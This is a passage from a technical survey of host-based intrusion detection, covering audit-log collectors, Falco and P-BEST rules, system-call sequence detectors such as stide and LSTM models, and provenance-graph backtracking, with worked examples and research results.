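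Their system, NoDrop, makes each thread process its own records. Each thread has a separate buffer, and when the buffer fills up, the thread must process the contents before it can continue. A busy program therefore slows itself down. In their tests, sysdig lost up to 90 per cent of events during an overload and NoDrop lost none. NoDrop slowed three popular applications by 4 per cent on average, however busy the program running alongside them was. But it depends on a memory-protection feature of certain Intel processors and was built for Linux 4.15. Mao and colleagues also warn that its design can cause deadlocks or crashes on current kernels.

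Mao and colleagues first released an alternative called Venus in 2025. It is a scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which task runs next. Tasks that produce few events go into an ordinary queue, and those that produce many can go into one of three others, each with a minimum waiting time between turns. The wait limits how fast these tasks can generate records and gives the collector time to process them. A small neural network chooses each task's queue based on the task's recent behaviour and the free space in the collector's buffer. The researchers trained the network by trial and error, with penalties for lost events and rewards for keeping the processor busy.

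Venus showed no losses when tested alongside sysdig and eAudit on eight workloads. On a file-searching workload, sysdig lost 39 per cent of events under Linux's default scheduler and 98.5 per cent under an alternative called LAVD. eAudit lost none under the default scheduler but 15 per cent under LAVD. A collector's loss rate therefore depends partly on the scheduler, which the collector's developers do not control.

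With sysdig, the two heaviest workloads took 49 per cent longer on average under Venus than under the default scheduler, because sysdig had to process the events it would otherwise have lost. Exchanging short messages between processes took more than twice as long with sysdig and about 20 times as long with eAudit, though still less than 0.3 milliseconds. Venus can also give less processor time to legitimate programs that make many system calls. The database Redis received up to 98 per cent less than under the default scheduler when it ran alongside a busy web server.

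Venus does not formally guarantee that every record will survive. Administrators have to calibrate the waiting times on each machine, and each collector had its own trained network. A version of the network given data only on the tasks' behaviour, not on the collector, prevented losses in training with 50 simultaneous searches but lost 55 per cent of records with 288. The full version handled both loads, but the test shows that a learned scheduler can seem reliable until the load exceeds what it was trained on.

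Nitro, the collector presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, tolerates small losses, at most 2.2 per cent in the 16-thread tests, and is designed to detect changes to the records it keeps. As the kernel creates each record, it combines the record with a secret key to update a short check value, then replaces the key. An intruder who later takes control cannot recover the old keys, so any earlier record the intruder changes will no longer match the check value. This protection lets Nitro leave records in memory for up to about a second, whereas eAudit tries to move them out within milliseconds. An intruder can still delete those records, and an auditor would then know that some were missing but could not recover their contents.

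A variant, Nitro-R, reduces the load by discarding the record of a system call if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within the past second. This cut redundant records by 88 per cent on the stress tests and by 50 per cent on more typical programs. The discarded records would usually be of little use to an investigator, but a detector that learns from the order or frequency of system calls would receive a different sequence from the one the program made.

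## Detection with written rules

A rule engine raises an alarm when all the conditions of a written rule hold. Some rules test the fields of one event, such as the name of a program that has just started. Others need several events in a certain order or within a certain time, so the engine has to remember earlier events. A rule can fail if the collector loses a record that the rule needs.

### IDES and NIDES

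In the early 1980s, SRI International, a research institute in California, began studying how to analyze audit trails automatically. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) describes the resulting detector, which ran on its own machine and flagged suspicious events on others. At first, IDES used only statistical profiles of users. SRI later added written rules, which checked the same audit records but raised separate alarms.

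Its successor, NIDES, kept both parts. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1995), in *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)*, list its 39 default rules, including ones for suspicious file transfers and the truncation of log files. A security officer could switch rules on and off while the system ran, or suppress all alarms about a chosen user.

Both systems used a rule engine called P-BEST, which Lindqvist and Porras (1999) describe in *Detecting Computer and Network Misuse Through the Production-Based Expert System Toolset (P-BEST)*. The engine stores each audit event as a "fact", a set of named values. When the stored facts satisfy a rule's conditions, the engine carries out that rule's actions, which may raise an alarm, delete a fact or add a new one. A new fact may satisfy another rule's conditions, so the engine can connect several events.

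One of their rules needs only a single event. It detects buffer overruns, in which an attacker gives a program an argument too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess changes what the program does. The usual targets are programs that run with root's permissions whoever starts them. On Solaris, a version of Unix from Sun Microsystems, the rule raises an alarm when:

- the event is a program start
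- the program runs with a different user's permissions from those of the person who started it
- its arguments contain control characters
- the audit record is longer than 400 bytes.

Lindqvist and Porras chose the length after examining about 4 million records of normal use, including more than 29,000 program starts. Only 0.15 per cent of those starts, or about 44, had records longer than 400 bytes, while every attack they tried produced a record of at least 500 bytes. The length test alone would have caused about 44 false alarms. With all four conditions, the rule caused none in a collection of over 35 million records. Most of those records were probably not program starts, though. If starts were as common as in the smaller sample, the rule was tested on about 250,000 starts.

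Detecting repeated failed logins requires remembering earlier failures. Suppose a security officer wants an alarm after five failures within a minute. For each failure, P-BEST stores a fact and adds one to a counter. When the counter reaches five, P-BEST raises the alarm and writes the stored failures to a log. Another rule deletes any failure more than a minute old and subtracts one from the counter.

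Lindqvist and Porras wrote these rules with one counter for the whole machine. Five colleagues who each mistype a password in the same minute will cause an alarm, while guesses spread over a day will not. A separate counter for each account would prevent that false alarm, but it would also miss someone who tried one password on many accounts. Wazuh, a current open-source monitoring system, uses the same approach. Its rules can specify a frequency and a timeframe, so that a rule fires only after another has matched a set number of times within a set number of seconds.

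### USTAT: following the state of the machine

Attackers can often reach the same result through different commands, and a rule written for one series of audit records will miss the others. Ilgun (1993) tried to avoid this problem with USTAT, a detector that read SunOS audit trails and described each attack by the changes it made to the machine. Ilgun, Kemmerer and Porras (1995), in *State Transition Analysis*, draw each attack as a diagram that leads from a secure state to a compromised one and includes only the actions the attack requires.

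Suppose an attack works only if any user can write to a certain file when a privileged program opens it. The attacker might create the file with those permissions or change them afterwards. A rule that matches a file creation followed by a permission change covers only the second method, while a rule that tests the file's permissions covers both. However, the detector has to work out the permissions from earlier events, so one lost record can make its result wrong. Someone also has to draw a diagram for every attack.

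### The DARPA evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared detectors for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. It recorded activity on a test network, added attacks at known times, and gave developers the network traffic and the audit logs of a Solaris machine. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann write in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* that the background traffic was realistic and the attacks were realistic and numerous. They also present LARIAT, a test network the laboratory later built to make such evaluations easier.

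In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh called the evaluations a monumental undertaking but considered some of the methods questionable and thought they might have biased the results. The laboratory had also published relatively little about how it validated its test data.

Validation matters most for false alarms. An attack may leave much the same audit records whatever else the machine is doing, but the number of false alarms depends entirely on the harmless activity. A rule against shells started by web servers will cause no false alarms on a test network where web servers have no legitimate reason to start one. Axelsson doubted the DARPA test for this reason, and the same doubt applies equally to the 35 million records on which the buffer-overrun rule caused no false alarms.

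### A Falco rule for web servers

Falco's rules are text files that an administrator can read and change. They use lists, such as the names of all common shells, and macros, which are named conditions that several rules can share. Falco has 90 rules and loads 25 of them by default (Falco, 2025). Administrators must install the others separately and may need to adapt them to their site.

Falco's *Default Rules* include one with the alarm message "Web server spawned shell". It is meant to detect an attacker who has found a way to run commands through a website, often by planting a script called a web shell. The rule has these conditions:

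| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
| `spawned_process` | A process has just loaded a new program |
| `spawned_by_web_server` | A web server such as nginx, Apache or PHP-FPM started the process |
| `proc.name in (shell_binaries)` | The new program is sh, bash or another listed shell |
| `not proc.cmdline` … (two tests) | The command line matches neither of two patterns used by health checks, which test whether a service is working |
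| `not user_known_web_server_shell_activities` | The administrator has not listed the activity as expected |

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a PHP website. PHP-FPM, which runs the site's code, creates a process that calls execve to load sh. The attacker's command is `id`, which prints the current account's name. Falco defines `spawned_process` as the end of an execve call, so Falco tests the rule only after the shell has loaded, too late to block it.

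The kernel event includes the new program and its arguments, but identifies the parent process and the user only by number. Falco looks up the parent's name in its process table and translates the user ID into an account name. It can also add the container's ID and Kubernetes labels. *Falco Cloud Native Security*, a book on the tool, calls this step enrichment. Enrichment depends on earlier events, so the parent's name may be missing if the parent has already ended.

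All the conditions hold, so Falco raises an alarm with "critical" priority. The message includes the shell, the web server, the full command line, the user, and the names of the shell's grandparent and great-grandparent. An analyst can see from this that PHP-FPM ran `id` through a shell, which a normal website has little reason to do.

Suppose the same server has a control panel, also written in PHP, and an administrator opens its status page. To show disk usage, PHP-FPM starts sh to run disk-usage.sh. The parent process, shell and user are the same as in the attack, and only the command line differs, so the rule fires again. Elastic's *Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server*, a similar rule in a commercial product, lists this as a known false positive because network management products often run shell commands from a built-in web server. An administrator who logs in over SSH and opens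 a shell does not trigger the Falco rule, because no web server started that shell.

The rule also misses anything the attacker does inside PHP-FPM, such as reading the site's database, because no new program starts. A companion rule covers web servers that start download tools or script interpreters directly, but according to Falco it is more sensitive and may need more adjustment.

The contributor JNC4 (2026) proposed both rules in January 2026 in *Add XPAV-derived detection rules for cryptominer, webshell, and container escape*, saying that Falco had no specific detection for web servers that start shells. But one of the 25 default rules, "Run shell untrusted", already covers shells started by various server programs, and its exceptions for nginx suggest that these include web servers. JNC4 reports that the new rules detected the intended behaviour in a laboratory, but gives no false-positive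 rate.

### Exceptions and the gaps they open

If the status page refreshes every minute, an administrator who keeps it open for an eight-hour day will cause 480 alarms. An exception can remove them. This one uses the format in Falco's *Rule Exceptions*:

```
exceptions:
  - name: panel_disk_usage
    fields: [proc.pname, proc.cmdline]
    comps: [=, =]
    values:
      - [php-fpm, "sh -c /srv/panel/disk-usage.sh"]
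```

The rule will now ignore a shell if PHP-FPM started it and the command line is exactly the one given. But the event contains the script's path and not its contents, so the exception would still apply if an intruder had altered disk-usage.sh. A second rule that reports changes to files in /srv/panel would close part of this gap.

An exception that named only php-fpm would turn the rule off for every PHP site on the server, though it would be easier to write and would keep working if the panel's developers renamed the script. Falco's documentation calls a process name alone too broad and recommends that exceptions identify the actor, action and target wherever possible.

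Exceptions accumulate because each site runs different software. Stemm reports in *Falco Rules Now Support Exceptions* that the rule for writes below /etc, where Linux keeps its settings, had about 90 exceptions. Before Falco introduced the format above, administrators added exceptions and other changes to the end of a rule's condition, where a small mistake could alter its meaning. In an example from Falco, a rule triggers when a process opens either of two files. Someone adds a third file with "or" but outside the brackets, so the rule triggers on every operation on that file, not just when a process opens it.

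Administrators may no longer know why an old exception exists or whether the program it was written for is still installed. Elastic lets them attach a comment and an expiry date to each exception, so one added for a temporary job need not leave a permanent gap in detection.

Some detection gaps are built into the rules. Falco's rule for changes to shell configuration files ignores changes made by shells because these are so common, which may cause missed detections, according to the rule's description. Another rule, for connections to servers known to control malware, cannot produce alerts until an administrator fills in a list of addresses, so a lack of alerts on a machine with an empty list is not evidence of safety.

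According to Falco's rule descriptions, many rules are noisy, and the one for files written directly below / or /root is perhaps the noisiest of its group. The descriptions do not give alarm counts or false-positive rates. A rate measured elsewhere would be a poor guide, because the control panel that causes 480 alarms a day at one site may not exist at another. Administrators can get a better estimate by running a new rule on their own machines for a few weeks and counting the alarms before anyone has to respond to them.

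### Strengths and limits of rules

Vigna, Eckmann and Kemmerer (2000) wrote that rule-based detectors usually produce few false positives but can detect only attacks that someone has modelled. How far this is true depends on the rule. The buffer-overrun rule is narrow and fits their description well. "Run shell untrusted" has dozens of exceptions, and the Falco project still advises administrators to set aside time for tuning it. But it can detect an attack through a previously unknown flaw, because it tests for the shell that follows rather than the flaw itself. Rules that match particular words in a command are less robust, because whoever runs the command chooses the words.

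When a rule raises an alarm, the analyst also knows which conditions were met and can check them against the event. With a statistical score of 107, the analyst still has to work out what was unusual.

The extra computation that profiles need slowed NIDES. When users complained, SRI traced the delay to the statistical part, which was keeping a category for each of the 100,000 to 300,000 files that some users had opened within four days. Changing how the profiles handled rare files cut the time for a test on 1.1 million Solaris audit records from more than 120 hours to five and a half.

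A correct rule must describe the harmful act exactly. Lindqvist and Porras asked 46 groups of students to write P-BEST rules to find attacks in a file-transfer server's records. Twenty-five groups got a completely correct answer. Eight more would probably have done so if they had not misread a vague part of the instructions.

A rule is hardest to write when the same act can be harmless or harmful. Falco has rules for package managers that run inside a container and for programs that were not in the container's original image. Intruders often install or download tools this way, but Falco's descriptions acknowledge that administrators do too when fixing a fault. An LLM agent may also install and download tools to repair a failing test.

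## Detection from sequences of system calls

A detector can work without written rules by learning the order in which a program normally makes its system calls and flagging any run that contains unfamiliar sequences. Most detectors of this kind ignore arguments such as file names, so they treat opening a settings file and opening a password file as the same event. They also need a log of nearly every call, because a collector that records only program starts gives them no sequences to learn.

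### Learning a program's patterns

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modeled their detector on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones. Earlier anomaly detectors mostly profiled users, but they profiled programs that run as root, because an attacker who takes over such a program can do the most damage and these programs do a narrower range of things than people.

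Two runs of the same program seldom make exactly the same calls from start to finish, but short stretches tend to repeat because both runs use the same code, which makes its calls at fixed places. For each call, the researchers recorded which calls followed it within a short window and how many places later each one came. A normal run of open, read, close gives three pairs: read one place after open, close two places after open, and close one place after read. The score of a new run is the percentage of its pairs that never occurred in a normal run.

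To record normal behaviour, the researchers sent 112 artificial messages through the mail server sendmail on Sun workstations and logged over 1.5 million system calls with strace. With a window of six calls, this trace contained only about 1,500 different pairs of calls, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 or so calls. When the researchers compared other programs with sendmail, roughly 5 to 32 per cent of the other programs' pairs were absent from sendmail's set.

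The researchers then ran three attacks on sendmail and one on lpr, the Unix printing program. The sunsendmailcp and decode attacks misused sendmail to change files. The syslog attack overflowed a buffer in sendmail to run the attacker's code, and lprcp used lpr to overwrite a file. With a window of six, sunsendmailcp produced 4.1 per cent unfamiliar pairs and decode only 0.3 per cent. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 1.8 per cent, more than some of the attacks.

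The researchers had added any unfamiliar pairs that appeared in normal mail to the stored set, so normal mail produced none and the experiment gives no false-positive rate. They expected the method to miss attacks that leave a program's own calls unchanged, such as seizing a file just after a root program creates it and before the program restricts access. An intruder who logs in with someone else's password would also go undetected.

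### Stide, step by step

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with exact sequences of a fixed length. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, call this method stide, for "sequence time-delay embedding". Their version works as follows:

1. Choose a window length *k*, run the program normally and record its calls.
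2. Slide the window along each run, one call at a time, and store every distinct sequence of *k* calls.
3. Slide the same window along a new run. A sequence that is not in the stored set is a mismatch.
4. Count the mismatches among the latest 20 sequences, and raise an alarm if the count reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose that fetch.py, the script from the earlier examples, normally makes eight calls after the interpreter has started: openat, read, close, socket, connect, write, read, close. It reads its settings, connects to a server, sends a request and reads the answer. In a new run, the sixth call is openat instead of write, so the script opens a file after connecting. With a window of three, each run contains 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 sequences:

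| Window | Normal run | New run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | openat, read, close | openat, read, close | Match |
| 2 | read, close, socket | read, close, socket | Match |
| 3 | close, socket, connect | close, socket, connect | Match |
| 4 | socket, connect, write | socket, connect, openat | Mismatch |
| 5 | connect, write, read | connect, openat, read | Mismatch |
| 6 | write, read, close | openat, read, close | Match |

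The mismatch rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent. The last sequence includes the changed call but still matches, because the script makes the same three calls when it reads its settings and stide does not store where in a run a sequence occurred. The 1996 method would find two unfamiliar pairs out of 13, or 15 per cent.

Step 4 counts mismatches over a short stretch because the mismatches caused by attacks tended to occur close together. One replaced call can affect at most *k* sequences. With a window of six and a threshold of six, a single replacement can raise an alarm by itself only if all six sequences that contain the call are mismatches.

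Gaps in the log can also cause mismatches. If the collector loses the record of one call, the calls on either side appear adjacent, which can create up to *k* − 1 sequences that the program never made. Threads are another difficulty, because Linux audit logs mix the calls of a process's threads in an order that depends on timing.

### Stronger signals and the first false-positive rates

Hofmeyr and colleagues used a window of ten. The normal set for sendmail had 1,318 sequences and took up about 9 kilobytes. Besides counting mismatches, they measured how much each unfamiliar sequence differed from the closest normal one. In the example above, "socket, connect, openat" differs from "socket, connect, write" in one position out of three, a difference of 0.33. The strength of a run's signal is the largest such difference in the run:

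| Event | Unfamiliar pairs, 1996 (window of 6) | Unfamiliar sequences, 1998 (window of 10) | Signal strength, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | 4.1% | 25% | 0.6 |
| syslog attack | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| decode | 0.3% | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp | 1.4% | 9% | 0.5 |
| Attack on an FTP server | Not tested | 38% | 0.7 |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4%, 1.7% | 22%, 33% | 0.6, 0.6 |
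| Forwarding loop | 1.8% | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

The percentages are higher for sequences partly because one changed call makes the whole sequence unfamiliar but leaves many of its pairs familiar. The forwarding loop still scores about as high as some attacks, so an analyst would have to investigate to tell them apart.

The 1998 study also measured false positives, using real print jobs from 77 machines at MIT. The researchers repeatedly built a normal set from 700 randomly chosen jobs and tested it on 2,066 others. They found about one false positive per 100 jobs, or two a day across all the machines. Doubling the training data halved the rate. When they trained on the earliest 700 jobs, they got only six false positives on the remaining 2,066.

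Three of those six came from a machine that lacked a file that lpr needed in order to contact the printing service. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that an administrator would want to know about such a fault. The other three came from someone printing through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which is unusual but harmless.

These rates are probably optimistic because the researchers chose a threshold that was barely sufficient to detect lprcp, the only attack in this test. An administrator cannot tune a detector this way for an unknown attack.

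Hofmeyr and colleagues were more willing to miss attacks than to cause false alarms. An attack that has to pass three independent detectors, each of which misses 20 per cent of attacks, escapes all three only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), whereas the false alarms add up. But detectors that read the same log are unlikely to be independent, because they will all miss an attack if the log lacks the relevant calls.

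### Comparing stide with more complex models

Stide treats a sequence that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a million times. Warrender and colleagues tested whether more elaborate models would do better, and collected much more data:

| Program | Normal runs | Calls in normal runs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| lpr at MIT | 2,703 | 2.9 million | Symbolic link (lprcp) |
| lpr at New Mexico | 4,298 | 2.0 million | Symbolic link (lprcp) |
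| named (internet name server) | 27 | 9.2 million | Buffer overflow |
| xlock (screen lock) | 72 | 16.9 million | Buffer overflow |
| login | 12 | 8,894 | Program replaced by one with a back door |
| ps (lists processes) | 24 | 6,144 | Program replaced by one with a back door |
| inetd (starts network services) | 3 | 541 | Exhausting network connections |
| stide itself | 13,726 | 15.6 million | Exhausting memory |
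| sendmail | 71,760 | 44.5 million | None |

They compared stide with three alternatives, including t-stide and a method based on RIPPER. T-stide also counts a sequence as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001 per cent of the training data. RIPPER learns rules for predicting the last call of a sequence from the earlier ones, and the method reports a mismatch when a call breaks a reliable rule.

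The third is a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states. Each state has one set of probabilities for the next system call and another for the next state. Most of the models had 40 states, about one for each type of call the program used. The detector flags a call if the model could have produced it only through a very unlikely step.

At the thresholds the researchers chose, stide, t-stide and the Markov models each detected 96.9 per cent of attacks on average, missing two runs of the altered login program. RIPPER detected 95.3 per cent. These averages come from few distinct attacks. For example, the 1,001 print jobs of lprcp are one attack, which counted as detected if any of the jobs raised an alarm.

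False positive rates varied more between programs than between methods, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Sendmail and the New Mexico printing data had the highest rates. Warrender and colleagues wanted a rate well below 1 in 1,000 sequences, because many runs are about a thousand calls long and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause roughly one false alarm per run. Even a much lower rate can be too high when attacks are rare.

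The Markov models were the most accurate on average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods. Markov models can accept small variations that stide would flag, and in these data such variations were always harmless. For example, if a program made the same call once, three times or four times in a row during training, a Markov model will probably accept two in a row, while stide will find at least some mismatches.

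The frequency variant, t-stide, was consistently worse than the others. Most of the long xlock run repeats the same five calls, which makes many other normal sequences look rare by comparison. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of model, though they presented their comparison as suggestive and did not test it for statistical significance.

### Why the window length matters

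Hofmeyr and colleagues missed one run of the decode attack when they used windows shorter than six system calls, but lengthening the window beyond six made little difference. Other researchers adopted six without knowing why it worked.

*Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) explains the effect of window length using minimal foreign sequences, which never occur in the training data although every shorter sequence within them does. If the training data contains only the sequences (open, read, close) and (stat, read, write), then (open, read, write) is new, but both of its pairs, open–read and read–write, are familiar. Stide therefore misses it with a window of two but detects it with a window of three. It can detect a minimal foreign sequence of length *m* only if its window length *k* is at least *m*.

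They tested this on artificial data by inserting minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into an ordinary stream. They tried every window length from 2 to 15, and stide detected an inserted sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. A detector based on the probability of each symbol given the previous ones succeeded at every window length, because the inserted sequences consisted of rare pieces that it could recognise as improbable.

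Tan and Maxion then examined the New Mexico data. In the difficult decode run, the shortest unfamiliar sequence had six calls: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. In every other attack run they list, the shortest had two. Six was therefore the right length for one run in one data set and has no wider significance. They add that nobody had shown that the attack caused the six-call sequence, which may have been normal behaviour missing from the training data.

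An earlier proposal was to choose the sequence length using conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next call is when the previous ones are known. In the New Mexico data, conditional entropy falls almost to zero at a length of about six or seven. But Tan and Maxion found a similar fall in 100,000 random symbols, where no symbol helps to predict the next. This happens because most long sequences occur only once in a limited sample, so the symbol that follows each one appears certain.

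An unnecessarily long window wastes computing power and may increase false positives, although Tan and Maxion say it does not reduce accuracy. Their claim is true of detecting attacks. Warrender and colleagues needed much more training data for a window of ten calls than for one of six, because there are many more possible sequences of ten, and stide still did slightly worse on average with the longer window. Normal data alone is not enough to choose the window length, because minimal foreign sequences appear only in new runs.

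### Arguments and newer data sets

If an attacker made fetch.py open a password file instead of settings.ini and send the contents to a different server, the order of calls could stay the same, so a detector would have to examine the arguments to notice the change. In *On the Learning of System Call Attributes for Host Based Anomaly Detection*, Tandon and Chan added arguments, return values and error codes to their models. On three data sets, the argument-based models detected more attacks than the sequence-based ones, with overhead they considered reasonable for continuous monitoring. But arguments can vary for harmless reasons. A backup program opens new files every day, so its detector has to learn which kinds of file are normal, not just a list of names.

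Many later studies use ADFA-LD, a collection of Linux system-call traces that Creech and Hu of the University of New South Wales released in 2013. It contains only each call's number, in order, so researchers cannot use it to test models that analyze call arguments. LID-DS, which Grimmer and colleagues introduced in 2019 and revised in 2021, also includes arguments, return values and thread IDs. The thread IDs let researchers separate the calls of different threads before building sequences.

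Creech and Hu also extended the method to calls that are not next to each other. A pattern might require an open, a connect and a write in that order, with any number of other calls between them. Such patterns can link steps of an attack that are too far apart to fit in a window of six or ten calls.

A recent result suggests that the choice of call patterns matters more than having a modern model. *Whetstones* (2026) tested a new sequence model on ADFA-LD using pairs of neighbouring calls. The model detected substantially fewer attacks than Creech and Hu's system, and the study attributes the difference to their hand-designed patterns. However, the two systems also used different classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patterns.

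### Neural language models of system calls

A language model estimates the probability of each word from the words before it, and the same technique works with system calls in place of words. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2016) describes such a model, trained on normal runs. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that keeps a summary of earlier inputs as it reads a sequence. It can therefore use calls from long before the current one, whereas Stide uses only the last few.

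The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its calls:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

A longer run has a lower probability even if nothing is wrong, so a detector might use the average of −ln P per call instead. Suppose the model gives ordinary calls a probability of 0.9 and one unexpected call a probability of 0.001. In a run of eight calls, the unexpected call raises the average from 0.11 to 0.96. In a run of 1,000 calls, the average stays at about 0.11. A short attack may therefore have little effect on the score of a long run. Stide avoids this problem by counting mismatches over 20 sequences at a time.

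To reduce false alarms, Kim and colleagues combined several simple classifiers, each trained to recognise a different kind of clearly normal sequence. They report far fewer false alarms than with other common ways of combining classifiers.

Later researchers tried other networks, partly to reduce computation. *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), a review, notes that LSTMs take a long time to train and that a GRU, a simpler network, needs fewer parameters. *LIGHT-HIDS* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network used in current LLMs, have since become prominent. A transformer can relate any call in a sequence to any other, but long sequences take more computing time and power.

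More powerful networks have not made detection from system-call sequences reliable everywhere. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM modelled on Kim's and two newer kinds of sequence model on the system calls of LLM agents. All of them did worse than detectors that used summary counts.

Other recent work gives the model more information about each event. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats audit logs as text, including the names of programs and files. Its system, SHIELD, uses a neural network trained on normal logs to find suspicious periods, then an LLM to investigate them. SHIELD's average precision was 98, 69 and 96 per cent on three data sets. AirTag, an earlier detector that also treats logs as text, reached 45 per cent on the third.

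The first stage is needed partly because the logs are too large for an LLM to read at once. One part of the first data set contains about 33 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 250 times as many as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, can process at once. In preliminary tests without the rest of SHIELD, LLMs recognised a well-known attack tool by its name but missed another that the attackers had given a meaningless name. They also tended to label uncommon but harmless behaviour as malicious.

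### When normal behaviour changes

All of these detectors rely on a program's normal behaviour being narrow enough to learn and stable enough for the learned profile to remain useful. If a program could make its calls in any order, every sequence would eventually enter the normal set and stide could never raise an alarm. Simple programs such as xlock suit this approach well, but sendmail suits it less well because it makes more kinds of calls in more orders.

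A software update can change the order of a program's system calls. Some of the altered login and ps programs that Warrender and colleagues studied were easy to detect because they were different versions from the originals, and an official update could cause false alarms for the same reason. The administrator then has to collect new normal runs, and any attack during that time may become part of the normal set.

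A program's normal set of sequences also depends on its configuration. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared the normal sets for lpr at MIT and New Mexico, which ran the same program on the same operating system. Only 141 sequences appeared in both, 29 per cent of the MIT set and 40 per cent of the New Mexico set. Each set detected the lprcp attack almost equally well, but a vendor that shipped one site's set to the other would have caused many false alarms there.

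Behaviour can change over time even at one site. The New Mexico printing data in the 1999 comparison covered fifteen months and produced more false positives than two weeks of data from MIT. Warrender and colleagues suspect that the longer period included more changes in the network and in what users did.

An informed attacker may also be able to act within the learned patterns.

Interpreters are a harder case because the order of their calls depends on the script they run. Python's own code may stay the same for months, but each script makes it read files, start programs and open connections in a different order. A normal set built from many scripts accepts sequences that are normal for one script but would be alarming in another. An administrator can keep a separate set for each script, as in the fetch.py example, but a newly written script has no normal runs to learn from.

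## Detection from graphs of processes, files and connections

Sequence detectors examine one program at a time, but attacks often pass between programs. A web server may save a file that a shell runs an hour later, and each program's calls can look normal on their own. A provenance graph links the two programs through the file. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the events between them.

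*Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the web server nginx receives a request, opens and reads a page, sends it to the client and closes the file. These five events involve only three nodes in the graph: nginx, the page and the client. Each edge records the type of system call and its time, while a node can hold details such as a file's path or a program's command line. Such graphs can grow to millions of nodes on production machines (*PIDSMAKER*; Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026).

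Whoever builds the graph also has to decide what counts as one node. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built graphs from the log of a Windows test machine, with 4,463 nodes when they identified a connection by its remote address alone and 24,623 when they included the port number.

### Walking back from an alarm

When a detector flags a suspicious file, an investigator wants to know how it got there. BackTracker, which King and Chen (2003) presented in *Backtracking Intrusions*, automates this search. It works with any detector that can point to a suspicious file, process or event. It identifies files by inode number so it can follow a file after it is renamed.

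Suppose that at 09:10 an integrity check finds that someone has altered disk-usage.sh, the control-panel script from the Falco example. The log contains these events:

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | PHP-FPM receives a request from client A | A → PHP-FPM |
| 09:01 | PHP-FPM receives a request from client B | B → PHP-FPM |
| 09:02 | PHP-FPM starts sh | PHP-FPM → sh |
| 09:03 | sh overwrites disk-usage.sh | sh → disk-usage.sh |
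| 09:04 | PHP-FPM receives a request from client C | C → PHP-FPM |

The arrows follow the possible flow of information, so a write points from the process to the file and a read points from the file to the process. The search begins with disk-usage.sh and goes through the log from the latest event to the earliest. It keeps an event only if the arrow ends at a node it has already reached:

1. The 09:04 event ends at PHP-FPM, which the search has not reached, so it ignores the event.
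2. The 09:03 event ends at disk-usage.sh, so it adds sh.
3. The 09:02 event ends at sh, so it adds PHP-FPM.
4. The 09:01 and 09:00 events end at PHP-FPM, so it adds clients B and A.

Client C does not appear because its request arrived after PHP-FPM had started the shell. A search that ignored time would have followed the arrow from C and returned all six nodes. The investigator can then search forwards from B to find everything else the attack could have affected, such as any process that has since run the altered script.

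King and Chen tested BackTracker on real attacks against honeypots, computers set up for intruders to find, and it highlighted the entry point each time. The method depends on a complete log. Without the 09:02 record, the search would stop at sh. But Houssel and colleagues concluded that most of the tools they studied cannot guarantee the integrity and availability of the events they capture.

### Dependence explosion

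In the example, client B sent the attack and client A was an ordinary visitor, but the search returned both. The kernel records what enters and leaves a process but not which input led to which output, so the search treats every earlier input as a possible cause. If PHP-FPM had already handled 10,000 requests that day, the graph would include up to 10,000 clients.

The number of possible causes multiplies at each long-running process. If a program has read 100 files, and the programs that wrote those files had each read 100 others, tracing back two steps leads to as many as 10,000 files. This growth is called dependence explosion. The graph still contains the true path, but an investigator may spend hours looking for it.

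BEEP, which Lee, Zhang and Xu presented in 2013, divides a process into units of work. Most long-running programs have a main loop that handles one request or task per iteration. BEEP finds these loops by analysing test runs, then modifies the program to make a recognisable system call at the start and end of each iteration. The log can then have a separate node for each unit. The 09:01 request and the 09:02 shell belong to the same unit, so the search reaches client B but not client A.

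Some units depend on others. For example, one part of a program may put a request in an in-memory queue for another part to handle. BEEP has to mark this transfer too, or the search will stop at the queue. Each program also has to be prepared in advance, because the kernel cannot identify where its units begin. LLM agents that handle several tasks in one process pose a similar problem, and some systems attach labels that follow each task's actions.

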